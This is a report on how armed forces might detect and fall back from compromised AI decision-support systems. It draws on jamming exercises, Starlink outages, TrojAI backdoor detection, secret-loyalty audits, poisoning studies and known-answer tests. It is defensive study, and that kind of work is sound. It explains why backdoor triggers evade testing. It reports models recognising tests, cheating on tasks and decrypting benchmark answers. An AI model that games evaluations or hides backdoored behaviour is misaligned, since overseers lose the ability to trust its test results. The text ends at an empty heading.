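The US Army's main test of these skills is a 14-day simulated war, which White (2026), in *How the Army’s training ‘crucible’ bases are changing*, describes as a "crucible" for a visiting brigade-sized force. At the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy as the resident opposing force. It fires simulated bullets but uses real jammers. The regiment's officers described how visiting units cope in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’*.

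The opposing force cannot cut a brigade off completely. A new satellite system for battalion headquarters and above is particularly hard to jam, and smaller units can usually reach some kind of backup. But after switching to a backup, soldiers used to a digital map showing everyone's position must work from crackling radio calls or brief text messages. Commanders struggle to keep up, decisions take longer, and subunits move without coordination, so the opposing force can destroy them one at a time. Capt. Ethan Christensen, who used to command the squadron with most of the jammers, said that success usually means getting the visiting brigade to commit its forces "in a piecemeal fashion". Capt. Jake Thomas, head of the information warfare section, sees "an over-reliance on technology". In these accounts, messages still get through under the PACE plan, but the brigade loses its advantage.

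The opposing force also eavesdrops on visiting units and deceives them. It intercepts their drone video, and when inexperienced operators leave their coordinates on the screen, it uses these to aim a simulated strike. It floods the area with AI-generated disinformation. It also uses software trained on online videos of the visiting commanders' speeches to imitate their voices and give fake orders. Col. Kevin Black, who commands the regiment, said that it had tested AI-written orders and voice spoofing "successfully", but did not say how many soldiers obeyed.

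The regiment has the same digital maps as everyone else, but Black said that it does not rely on them and that it sends information through all four levels of its PACE plan all the time, so losing one level makes little difference. The captain leading each troop decides when to switch, without waiting for a technician or for approval from above. This requires officers who understand their communications. In visiting units, officers trained as tankers or infantry often do not know how the network can fail, while signals soldiers know the network but not how it fits the battle plan.

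The regiment also gets far more practice. Thomas has spent seven years there, at eight to ten battles a year, or 56 to 70 in total. Breaking Defense describes giving every brigade that much practice as impractical. The regiment also has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, though fewer armoured vehicles, and always fights on the same ground.

These are officers' observations rather than measurements. They include no decision times and no comparison with brigades that fought without jamming. A unit that has fought 60 battles would probably beat most visitors anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from jamming. The officers are also judging their own success. Their account alone would be weak evidence, but recent wartime experience is consistent with it.

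### When satellite links failed in Ukraine

Ukrainian units depend for much of their communication on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. On the night of 24 July 2025, an internal software failure at SpaceX took the service down for two and a half hours. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces: "Starlink is down across the entire front." Units flew missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations.

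Some units carried on that night, though they could do less. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that combines drone video from across the front, therefore overstated the effect when he said that without the internet the ability to fight is "practically gone". Komersant's *Starlink fails again at the frontline* reports that the whole front lost the service again in a later outage, this time for about an hour.

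Russian units had a longer test starting in February 2026, when SpaceX began switching off terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with Ukrainian systems (Kolomychenko, 2026). This cut off Russians who had been using Starlink without permission. According to The Insider, they could still communicate, but they made decisions more slowly and coordinated less well, especially when firing at moving targets. The opposing force in California reports very similar effects. Some Russian drone pilots went back to radio, but a Ukrainian officer says in The Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* that he could intercept their messages.

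The Ukrainian General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. These figures come from one side in the war, and the higher one covers only a single day. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that the drop was not universal.

On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). An open-source project cited in Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) recorded 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's daily average, though a count for one day can also vary for other reasons, such as the weather. Crews had to keep testing which speeds worked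 and change their tactics accordingly.

The Starshield speed limits ended on 24 October and returned in November. President Zelenskyy said they affected the whole front line as well as Russian-occupied areas (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). Military sources later told Myronyshena that they affected only the occupied areas (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). According to Zelenskyy, SpaceX denied there were any restrictions and blamed a technical issue (Cook, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

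Of these cases, the speed limits most resemble a compromised AI system. The service mostly worked, it failed only under certain conditions, and the supplier and the users disagreed about whether anything was wrong. But the crews could find the limit by trial, because they could see when a drone lost its connection.

### Noticing and diagnosing a compromised AI

The lessons from this training about how people behave apply to AI almost unchanged. A force that uses its fallback only in emergencies will be slow and badly coordinated when it has to switch. Users should be able to make the switch because they feel the effects of an attack first. The procedures for detecting an attack apply less well to AI.

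Most of the triggers in a PACE plan react to silence or delay, but a compromised system can still respond on time. If the AI in the fictional targeting cell left out a missile launcher, checks on the link would show nothing unusual. The rule about drifting coordinates is more useful because it reacts to where the shells land. However, it works only when someone outside the system can see the error, so it would not reveal that the AI had omitted a target, because no shell would land in the wrong place.

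Spoofing is a closer comparison to AI compromise than jamming or lost communications, because a spoofed unit also believes that all is well. But authentication, which defends against spoofing, would not detect a compromised AI system, because it verifies who sent a message and not whether the message is true. An impostor fails authentication because it lacks the secret. A compromised AI system is the genuine system with genuine credentials, so it would pass every challenge, just as a poisoned model can carry its developer's valid signature.

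The Army's advice to be suspicious applies to AI better than its passwords do, but current training on AI tends to stress confidence. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page on using AI when communications are poor includes realistic testing and red-teaming, in which people play the enemy, to help personnel use AI confidently. For American forces, Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Both address a real problem, because soldiers who distrust a sound tool waste it, as they do when they blame a bomb-blocking device for a fault caused by a loose cable. Radio authentication suggests a way to combine suspicion with confidence. Operators ask every caller for the day's password, so asking doesn't imply suspicion of a particular caller. Checks on an AI system could be just as routine.

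A compromised AI is also harder to diagnose than a jammed radio. A radio operator can disconnect the antenna to find out whether the noise comes from inside the set. An analyst could try something similar by removing a suspect document and asking the AI the same question again. If the bad answer remains, that document was not the cause. If it disappears, the analyst still can't tell whether the model is compromised. The document may have contained a false report or a hidden instruction that misled an intact model, or it may have triggered a backdoor in a compromised one.

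### Reach and timing

Jammers have limited reach. The U.S. Army calls it a common misperception that they affect every transmitter on the battlefield, and even the opposing force in California, with all its equipment, cannot silence a brigade. A flaw in an AI model, however, is present everywhere the force runs that model. The Starlink outage is a closer comparison to this than jamming is, because one software fault affected the entire front at once. MITRE similarly notes that cyber incidents can spread from one network to everything that depends on it.

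Four channels give much less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each channel fails one day in ten, independently of the others. All four then fail together one day in 10,000 (0.1⁴ = 0.0001). But if all four carry the output of the same model, and that model is wrong one day in ten, the staff receives wrong information on every channel one day in ten, and adding a fifth would not help. Radio channels are not fully independent either, because an enemy can jam several bands at once. McFarlane considers the traditional step-by-step PACE plan "dead" for this reason.

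Attackers can choose when to jam a signal or trigger a backdoor in an AI model. The U.S. Army treats timing as critical when it plans its own jamming. But a jammer has to be within range and switched on, so its victims can locate and destroy it, which is why units report jamming even when they have overcome it. A dormant backdoor emits no signal. It could remain in a model through years of exercises and small operations and first activate during the most important battle. Units cannot rehearse against an unknown trigger the way they rehearse against jamming, which they can roughly predict.

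### An adviser that can argue, and backups that contain software

When an analyst questions a strange recommendation, a language model, unlike a jammed radio, can reply with reasons that may be good enough to settle the doubt. This can happen without an attacker. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models had interpreted doubtful evidence in ways that let them carry on. The nearest equivalent in electronic warfare is the fake commander's voice, which soldiers test by asking for something it cannot supply rather than debating with it. A staff that doubts its AI should likewise look for evidence elsewhere, because further questions to the same system only produce more of its output.

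Backup communications may also use software. McFarlane's replacement for the old PACE plan is a mesh network that splits and encrypts messages and sends the pieces by several routes at once, without waiting for a person to choose. The supplier REDCOM's *Auto-PACE* automates the switch from one PACE level to the next. The opposing force in California similarly uses every channel all the time, but its junior officers stay in charge of the switching. Automatic routing is faster and probably necessary against heavy jamming. It does not require AI, but if a force uses AI for routing, a fault in that AI could delay or misdirect the order to stop using AI.

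Paper orders can still carry an AI system's mistakes. On the Modern War Institute card, Maven is part of the primary channel and a courier with paper orders is the emergency one. An enemy cannot jam the courier, but if a staff officer wrote the order from a mistaken Maven summary, the courier will deliver that mistake in an order with an authentic stamp. A fallback for AI therefore has to provide another source of information as well as another route for messages.

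For the same reason, the trained response of continuing the mission after losing contact could do harm. It makes sense for an aircraft that has only lost contact, because its last order was good. But if a staff discovers that its AI is compromised, the orders already given are in doubt, and so are the target lists that units took with them days ago. Continuing as briefed could mean carrying out the attacker's plan. Commander's intent offers some protection, because a soldier who knows the purpose of an attack may notice that a target does not serve it. But a pilot who knows the purpose may still not know whether the building below is still a barracks or has become a school. The card adds a safeguard by requiring positive identification of the target even when a unit is acting on intent alone.

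## Testing a system for hidden faults

No single test can be relied on to find a hidden fault in an AI model, because the fault may appear only under conditions that the tester never creates. A force can check where a model came from, question it, examine its internal workings and give it tasks with known answers. Each method catches different faults, and some need access that only the supplier has.

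| Test | When | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File signature | On delivery and at each loading | A swapped or altered file | Anything already in the model when the developer signed it |
| Training records | During development | Changed sources and some poisoned documents | Poison that looks like ordinary data |
| Behavioural audit | Before fielding | Faults that are common under test conditions | Faults whose trigger is absent, or that the model shows only in real use |
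| Inspection of internals | Before fielding | Some backdoors, mostly in small models | Weak backdoors, and perhaps most faults in very large models |
| Known-answer test | During operations | Frequent faults, including new ones | Rare faults and absent triggers |

### File signatures and training records

A signature exposes a swapped file and also helps confirm that test results apply to the system in use. If testers audit a model in March and staff load it in June, matching checksums show that both used the same file. Updating the model changes the file, so the March audit is only weak evidence about the new version.

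A checksum can detect changes only in the files it covers. A decision-support system also depends on written instructions, settings and databases, and changes to these can alter its answers while the model stays the same. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an attack on AI coding assistants that used invisible characters in a configuration file to instruct them to write insecure code. A checksum of the model alone would still have matched. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the force does not have the file and must rely on the supplier to check it.

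Training records cover the period before the signature. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that such records could help detect. A large dataset is sometimes spread across many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the content, and developers who still trust the address will download it. A record with a checksum for each item would expose the switch, but not poisoned data that was already there when the developer made the record.

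Developers can also screen the data itself. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5 percent of the mixture was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. The figure was three of five at 6.25 percent and one of three at about 3 percent. Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

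These counts are tiny, and the screening missed many poisoned conversations. A random 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13, so the top rating caught fewer than half. Attackers may also need much less poisoned data. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the largest model tested by Souly and colleagues made up about one part in 600,000 of its training text. A screener who read 100 random samples would almost certainly see none of them, so the developer would have to screen everything to find them. Lamerton and Roger add that attackers may be able to write training data that gets past such monitors.

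### How many tests are enough

A military buyer often cannot see the training data, so it has to test the finished model. In a behavioural audit, testers give the model tasks and judge its answers. Suppose a fault appears on a share *q* of inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore:

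1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 percent of inputs, 299 tests on randomly chosen inputs have a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once. The table also shows the labour required of the fictional targeting cell, which has 240 staff hours a day and spends 8 of them on each target it works out by hand.

| Share of inputs with the fault | Tests for a 95 percent chance of catching it | Days of the whole cell's labour |
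|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 1,000 |

A fault that affects 1 percent of inputs has about a 95 percent chance of showing up in 299 tests. Passing them all does not mean the system is 95 percent likely to be sound. A fault on 0.1 percent of inputs could easily remain, and at 300 proposals a day it would affect a target about every three days. This calculation assumes that testers recognise every wrong answer. If they notice only half, they need about twice as many tests.

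More importantly, the formula assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in war. If no test contains a backdoor's trigger, then *q* is zero for the tests, and the chance of catching the fault is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 however many tests there are. Testers are very unlikely to guess the trigger, because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can make 125 trillion phrases, and the trigger might instead be a painted marker or a date.

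### Auditing models with secret loyalties

Auditors can improve on random tests by looking for something they already suspect. Lamerton and Roger measured how much this helps by auditing their own models, which secretly favoured one politician. They set up audits at five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that a model can have a secret loyalty.
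3. The auditor also knows what activates the loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not what activates it.
5. The auditor knows both.

The researchers tried five techniques at each level: asking the model directly, writing the beginning of its answer, writing the beginning of its private notes, having it continue raw text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model.

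At the first three levels, no technique detected the loyalty in any of the 3,150 answers from seven trained models, even when the auditor knew what activated it. Once the auditor knew the politician's identity, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17 percent, with the highest rate coming from direct questions to the model with 7 billion parameters. For models trained on a smaller share of poisoned data, no technique did better than about 3 percent.

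Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that stages whole conversations with the model under audit. Petri could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones until it had both pieces of information. With both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three main models. However, the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, so a suspicious answer is weak evidence without a comparison. One useful comparison is to repeat the test with other politicians' names. In a separate audit with the five techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour 18 percent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others.

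These audits are therefore much better at confirming a suspected fault than at finding one nobody suspects. Without a suspicion, an auditor would have to try every plausible beneficiary with every plausible activating condition. Testing 50 beneficiaries and 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations. A military auditor could shorten the list of beneficiaries, perhaps to enemy states and the supplier's owners, but the list of conditions would still be long.

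The loyalty often did not appear in Petri's conversations, even when all the conditions for it were met. A loyalty that appeared more often would help its beneficiary more, but it would also give auditors more chances to see it.

### When a model recognises the test

An audit predicts how a model will behave in service only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI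 and Google did best in its family. All three companies have since released newer models.

If a misaligned model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, a fault that affects 1 percent of real inputs appears in only 0.1 percent of tests. By the detection formula, testers then need about 3,000 tests instead of 300. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the fault. A simple backdoor does not need to recognise tests, because it stays inactive until its trigger appears at the moment the attacker chooses. Test awareness is a bigger problem with misaligned models and with secret loyalties that have no fixed trigger.

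Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. The evidence on whether they do is recent and mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could finish by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used a single task, and calls it very tentative.

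Anthropic's own figures also suggest a rise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits and linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not publish whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

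OpenAI research found that models can look worse in tests than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured made a large difference, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model may also misbehave in a test because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

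Testers cannot correct for test awareness by lowering every score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signs of test awareness in all six open models they examined, and these signs did not always match what the models wrote.

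An audit that uses an invented country and tidy data would probably be easy for a model to recognise as a test. Records of past operations make better tests, as long as the model has not already seen how those operations ended. Testers can also compare a model's audit results with a sample of its live work, as OpenAI has begun to do.

### Inspecting a model's internals

Looking inside a model avoids some of these problems because the tester does not have to rely on the model's answers. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether inspection could reveal backdoors, which it calls trojans. Reese and colleagues published the final results in January 2026.

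The test team trained 19,264 models, from small malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. About half had backdoors. Research teams wrote programs to detect the backdoored models and submitted these programs in sealed software packages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran each package on models the researchers had never seen, with no network connection, so nobody could intervene while the program ran.

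Most of the programs used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar ones for comparison, but in a large model a backdoor's traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to find an input that produces it. It was arguably more successful, especially on larger models, but it needs much more computing power and relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

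A version for language models, called BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden response and checks whether the model completes the rest with unusual confidence. This suits backdoors that produce a fixed text, but a secret loyalty may not produce one.

TrojAI scored its detectors on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, which here measures the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Trigger inversion scored between 0.61 and 1.00 across 17 rounds, and the best team reached at least 0.91 in 15 of them. Two teams got perfect scores on language models, but that test set contained only 12. BAIT scored 0.98 in a larger trial of 125 models run by its own developers.

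The perfect scores did not hold up when evaluators ran the four best detectors from the same round on 12 language models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to what guessing would achieve. In a different round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor isn't always much harder to find. A weak backdoor may still be enough for an attacker. If an enemy paints a trigger on hundreds of vehicles, one that works half the time still protects many of them.

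False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look and act like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. False alarms would cause more trouble in service than in the programme, where half the models had backdoors. Suppose only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. It would flag about 50 clean models for each backdoored one, so a flagged model would be clean about 98 percent of the time. A flag would justify a closer look but would not prove an attack. The programme also tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

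A detector built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and finding a backdoor did not mean that anyone could remove it. In one trial on image classifiers, the best repair method cut the trigger's success rate to 7 percent while the backdoored models kept 96 percent accuracy on ordinary images. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean.

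They describe large language models as "a security crisis". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. They list larger frontier models among the gaps, so TrojAI's scores are weak evidence about the commercial models that armed forces now use. They recommend combining inspection with provenance checks, adversarial testing, filters and continuous monitoring.

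Testers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the signals inside a model. In TrojAI's language models, probes scored 0.998 on average when the attacker's response came right after the trigger in training. The average was 0.865 when the response came at a random later point, so a small change in how the attacker prepares the data can make the backdoor harder to find. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying such methods on secret loyalties, which they audited only from the outside. These methods need access to the model's internals, which requires the supplier's cooperation if the model is a closed commercial one.

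### Known-answer tests during operations

These checks can all be finished before a system enters service, but any of them can miss something. Banerjee and Aarne therefore include AI control, which means monitoring a model for bad behaviour while it works, since nobody may ever be certain it is sound. One way to do this is with known-answer tests, in which the tester has the correct result and the system does not.

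In the fictional targeting cell, an officer could add pictures in which analysts have already found an enemy missile launcher. If the AI leaves the launcher out, the staff know something is wrong. With ten such tests a day among 300 proposals, the cell would have about a 10 percent chance each day of catching a fault that affects 1 percent of inputs. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take a month.

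The tests have to look like ordinary work, and someone has to remove each test target before it can reach a weapon. Testers also need to keep the answers where the AI cannot access them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but in some cases recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A military system that can search the staff's files could do something similar, so a printed list in a safe may be better than a file on the network.

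### DASH: bait tasks in a simulated team

Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, simulated a military-style team that uses known-answer tests, which they call bait tasks. The US Army paid for part of the research, and two of the researchers work at its research laboratory. The team has several uncrewed ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst, and an attacker can compromise any of them. A command centre, which the simulation assumes to be secure, runs the process:

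1. Vehicles photograph possible targets, and nearby vehicles look from other angles.
2. The AI agent classifies each picture. If its uncertainty is above 0.25, it asks the analyst.
3. The command centre compares the answers. Agreement raises the trust score of everyone involved, and disagreement lowers it.
4. If a member's score falls below 0.3, the command centre gives that member a bait task, such as photographing an object it has planted or classifying a picture it has already checked.
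5. A member that passes gets its trust score reset to 1. If it fails, recovery begins.

Recovery means reinstalling a vehicle's software, retraining the AI on trusted data or replacing the analyst. These take two, three and five units of time respectively, and standby vehicles, AI agents and analysts fill in meanwhile. Another passage in the paper orders steps 3 and 4 differently. There, failed bait tasks lower the trust score, and a low score then leads to an integrity check.

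The trust score *T* at time *t* is:

*T* = (*C* + 10) / (*N* + 10) × e^(−0.001*t*)

*N* is the number of tasks the member has completed, and *C* is the number on which it agreed with the consensus. The tens keep a few early mistakes from ruining a new member's score. The last term slowly lowers every score, so even a perfect member eventually gets a bait task.

The trust score this formula produces barely distinguishes a sound system from one with a rare, well-chosen fault. Without the slow decline, a member that is always wrong falls below the 0.3 threshold after 24 tasks, since 10/34 is about 0.29. A member that is wrong half the time never does, because its score levels off at 0.5. A member that is wrong 1 percent of the time scores about 0.99. With the decline included, and one task per unit of time, that member reaches the threshold after about 1,194 tasks, and a member that is never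 wrong reaches it after about 1,204.

Restoring full trust after a passed bait task is a further weakness, because a compromised AI will pass if the task does not contain its backdoor's trigger. Giving bait tasks at random times, rather than only when trust falls, would at least test a system that usually looks reliable.

The simulation compared four schemes, running each 100 times. The last column shows mission success in an experiment with a moderate attack rate and team members that were especially easy to compromise.

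| Scheme | Members share information | Defences | Bait tasks | Mission success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DASH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 80 percent |
| Without bait tasks | Yes | Yes | No | About 60 percent |
| Defences only | No | Yes | No | About 20 percent |
| Baseline | No | No | No | About 10 percent |

Bait tasks added about 20 percentage points in this experiment. Sharing information, which included letting the AI ask the analyst for help, added about 40. Much of the advantage over the baseline therefore came from teamwork rather than testing. Full DASH also cost about 50 percent more than the cheaper schemes.

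Wan and colleagues give three different figures for their most important result, DASH's mission success rate under the heaviest attack. The rate is about 80 percent in the abstract, about 70 in the results section and about 60 in the conclusion. All three figures are far above the baseline's rate of under 10 percent. The abstract's figure may have come from the experiment in the table.

The simulation's results do not predict performance in a real war. The AI sorted small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of research images, into five types such as cars, trucks and animals. The researchers also assumed that attacks would succeed 30 percent of the time against a vehicle, 10 percent against the AI and 5 percent against the analyst. The simulation supports the idea that regular bait tasks can limit the damage when compromised members often give wrong answers, but it does not show that these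 tasks would expose a backdoor waiting for its trigger.

The enemy may supply that trigger, however. A marker painted on vehicles has no effect until the vehicles appear in pictures the AI sees, so known-answer tests made from recent battlefield pictures have some chance of containing the marker. Old pictures with settled answers take less work to use but may date from before the enemy started using the marker. Working out ten fresh answers a day by hand would take the targeting cell 80 hours, a third of its labour.

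## Checking AI advice against independent sources

Known-answer tests cover only cases that the staff have already worked out. To check an AI system's live advice, the staff need another source that is unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time. Aircraft can use this method to detect false satellite signals.

### How a navigation system detects spoofing

An aircraft's inertial sensors measure its acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. The navigation system uses these measurements and the last known position to estimate where the aircraft is now, then compares that estimate with the satellite position. Both positions contain small errors, so the system raises an alarm only when they differ by more than normal error can explain.

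Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, describe a monitor of this kind. For a single measurement, its test statistic comes down to:

*q* = *d*² / *s*²

Here *d* is the difference between the satellite measurement and the prediction, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference when nothing is wrong. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the designers will accept. For a false alarm rate of 1 percent and one measurement, it is 6.63, from the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared normal errors.

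Suppose *s* is 5 metres. A difference of 15 metres gives *q* = 225/25 = 9, which sets off the alarm, but a difference of 8 metres gives only 2.56, which does not. The monitor also adds up the values of *q* over time, and a persistent error raises the total faster than the threshold for the total rises. If the difference stays at 8 metres, the total after eight measurements is 20.48, just above the threshold of 20.09.

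A patient attacker may still avoid detection. The system keeps correcting its prediction with satellite measurements, so a false signal that drifts slowly can pull the prediction along with it. Such an attack is difficult in practice because wind gusts and the autopilot cause movements that the inertial sensors register but the false signal doesn't reflect. In simulated landings of a Boeing 747, Tanıl and colleagues found spoofing easy to detect unless the attacker could track the aircraft with almost perfect accuracy and no delay.

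A low false-alarm rate does not show that a monitor works, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a smartphone study that achieved a low rate but did not test its method on spoofed signals.

### Four sources to compare with the AI

A staff can compare AI advice with at least four kinds of source.

| Source | What it could expose | How it could share the AI's error |
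|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, such as a new satellite picture | An outdated or false database entry | A decoy fools the camera too |
| An analyst working blind | Most faults in the model | The analyst reads the same false report |
| An older rule-based system | Strange rankings or omissions | It uses the same database |
| A model from another developer | Tampering at one developer | Both models learned from the same text |

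Analysts can check the AI's advice blind by recording their own answer before they see the AI's, so that it cannot influence them. They also need to start from the raw material, because the AI's list of targets does not include what the AI left out. Maven has replaced several older systems, and keeping one in service may be useful as a check on Maven's output as well as a fallback.

Position errors have a well-understood normal range, but errors in AI advice do not, so the staff have to measure how often the sources disagree when nothing seems wrong. Suppose the AI and an analyst who has not seen its answers normally disagree on 8 of every 100 pictures. Chance alone would produce 15 or more disagreements in only about 1 percent of batches of 100, so 15 would be a reasonable alarm threshold. A backdoor that affects one picture in 300 would hardly change the count. To catch such rare faults,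 the staff have to investigate individual disagreements, especially over targets where a mistake would be serious.

### What makes a source independent

Two sources are independent if learning that one is wrong doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI models that write and test software, calls different vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Vendors train on overlapping public text, may build on the same base models and test their products against the same benchmarks. The study recommends measuring how often models fail together and repeating the measurement whenever one of them changes.

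Shared inputs can matter more than shared training. At Minab, another developer's model would probably have repeated the mistake if it had relied on the same outdated entry, but the satellite pictures did not depend on that entry. One intruder could also alter both models if they run on the same network or receive updates through the same service.

A source can lose its independence over time, as the inertial prediction does when false satellite measurements keep correcting it. If staff adjust an older system's rules whenever it disagrees with the AI, it will eventually agree with the AI even when the AI is wrong. Analysts who learn their job by studying the AI's answers could also come to repeat its mistakes.

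### What shared errors cost

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no judgement. If the models err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate at which both err is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

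If a main model and a checking model each err on 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both err on the same 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of cases. If the checking model instead repeats 40 percent of the main model's errors, both err on the same 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 percent, which is eight times as many and corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.37. The table applies these rates to the targeting cell's 300 proposals a day, treating each as a yes-or-no question.

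| Per day | Independent errors | 40 percent repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's errors | 15 | 15 |
| Errors that the checking model exposes | 14.25 | 9 |
| Errors that both models make | 0.75 | 6 |
| Disagreements to resolve | 28.5 | 18 |

Even with shared errors, the check exposes nine mistakes a day that would have gone unnoticed with the main model alone. But a staff that assumed the errors were independent would expect about one undetected error every day or two, when there would actually be six a day.

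### Programs that failed together

Long before language models, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another.

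Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million random cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students at both universities had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

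In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases, more than half of all failures. Voting did little to correct a shared geometry mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases. A vote can therefore protect a staff from a single bad model much better than from an error that most of its models share.

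### How often language models make the same mistakes

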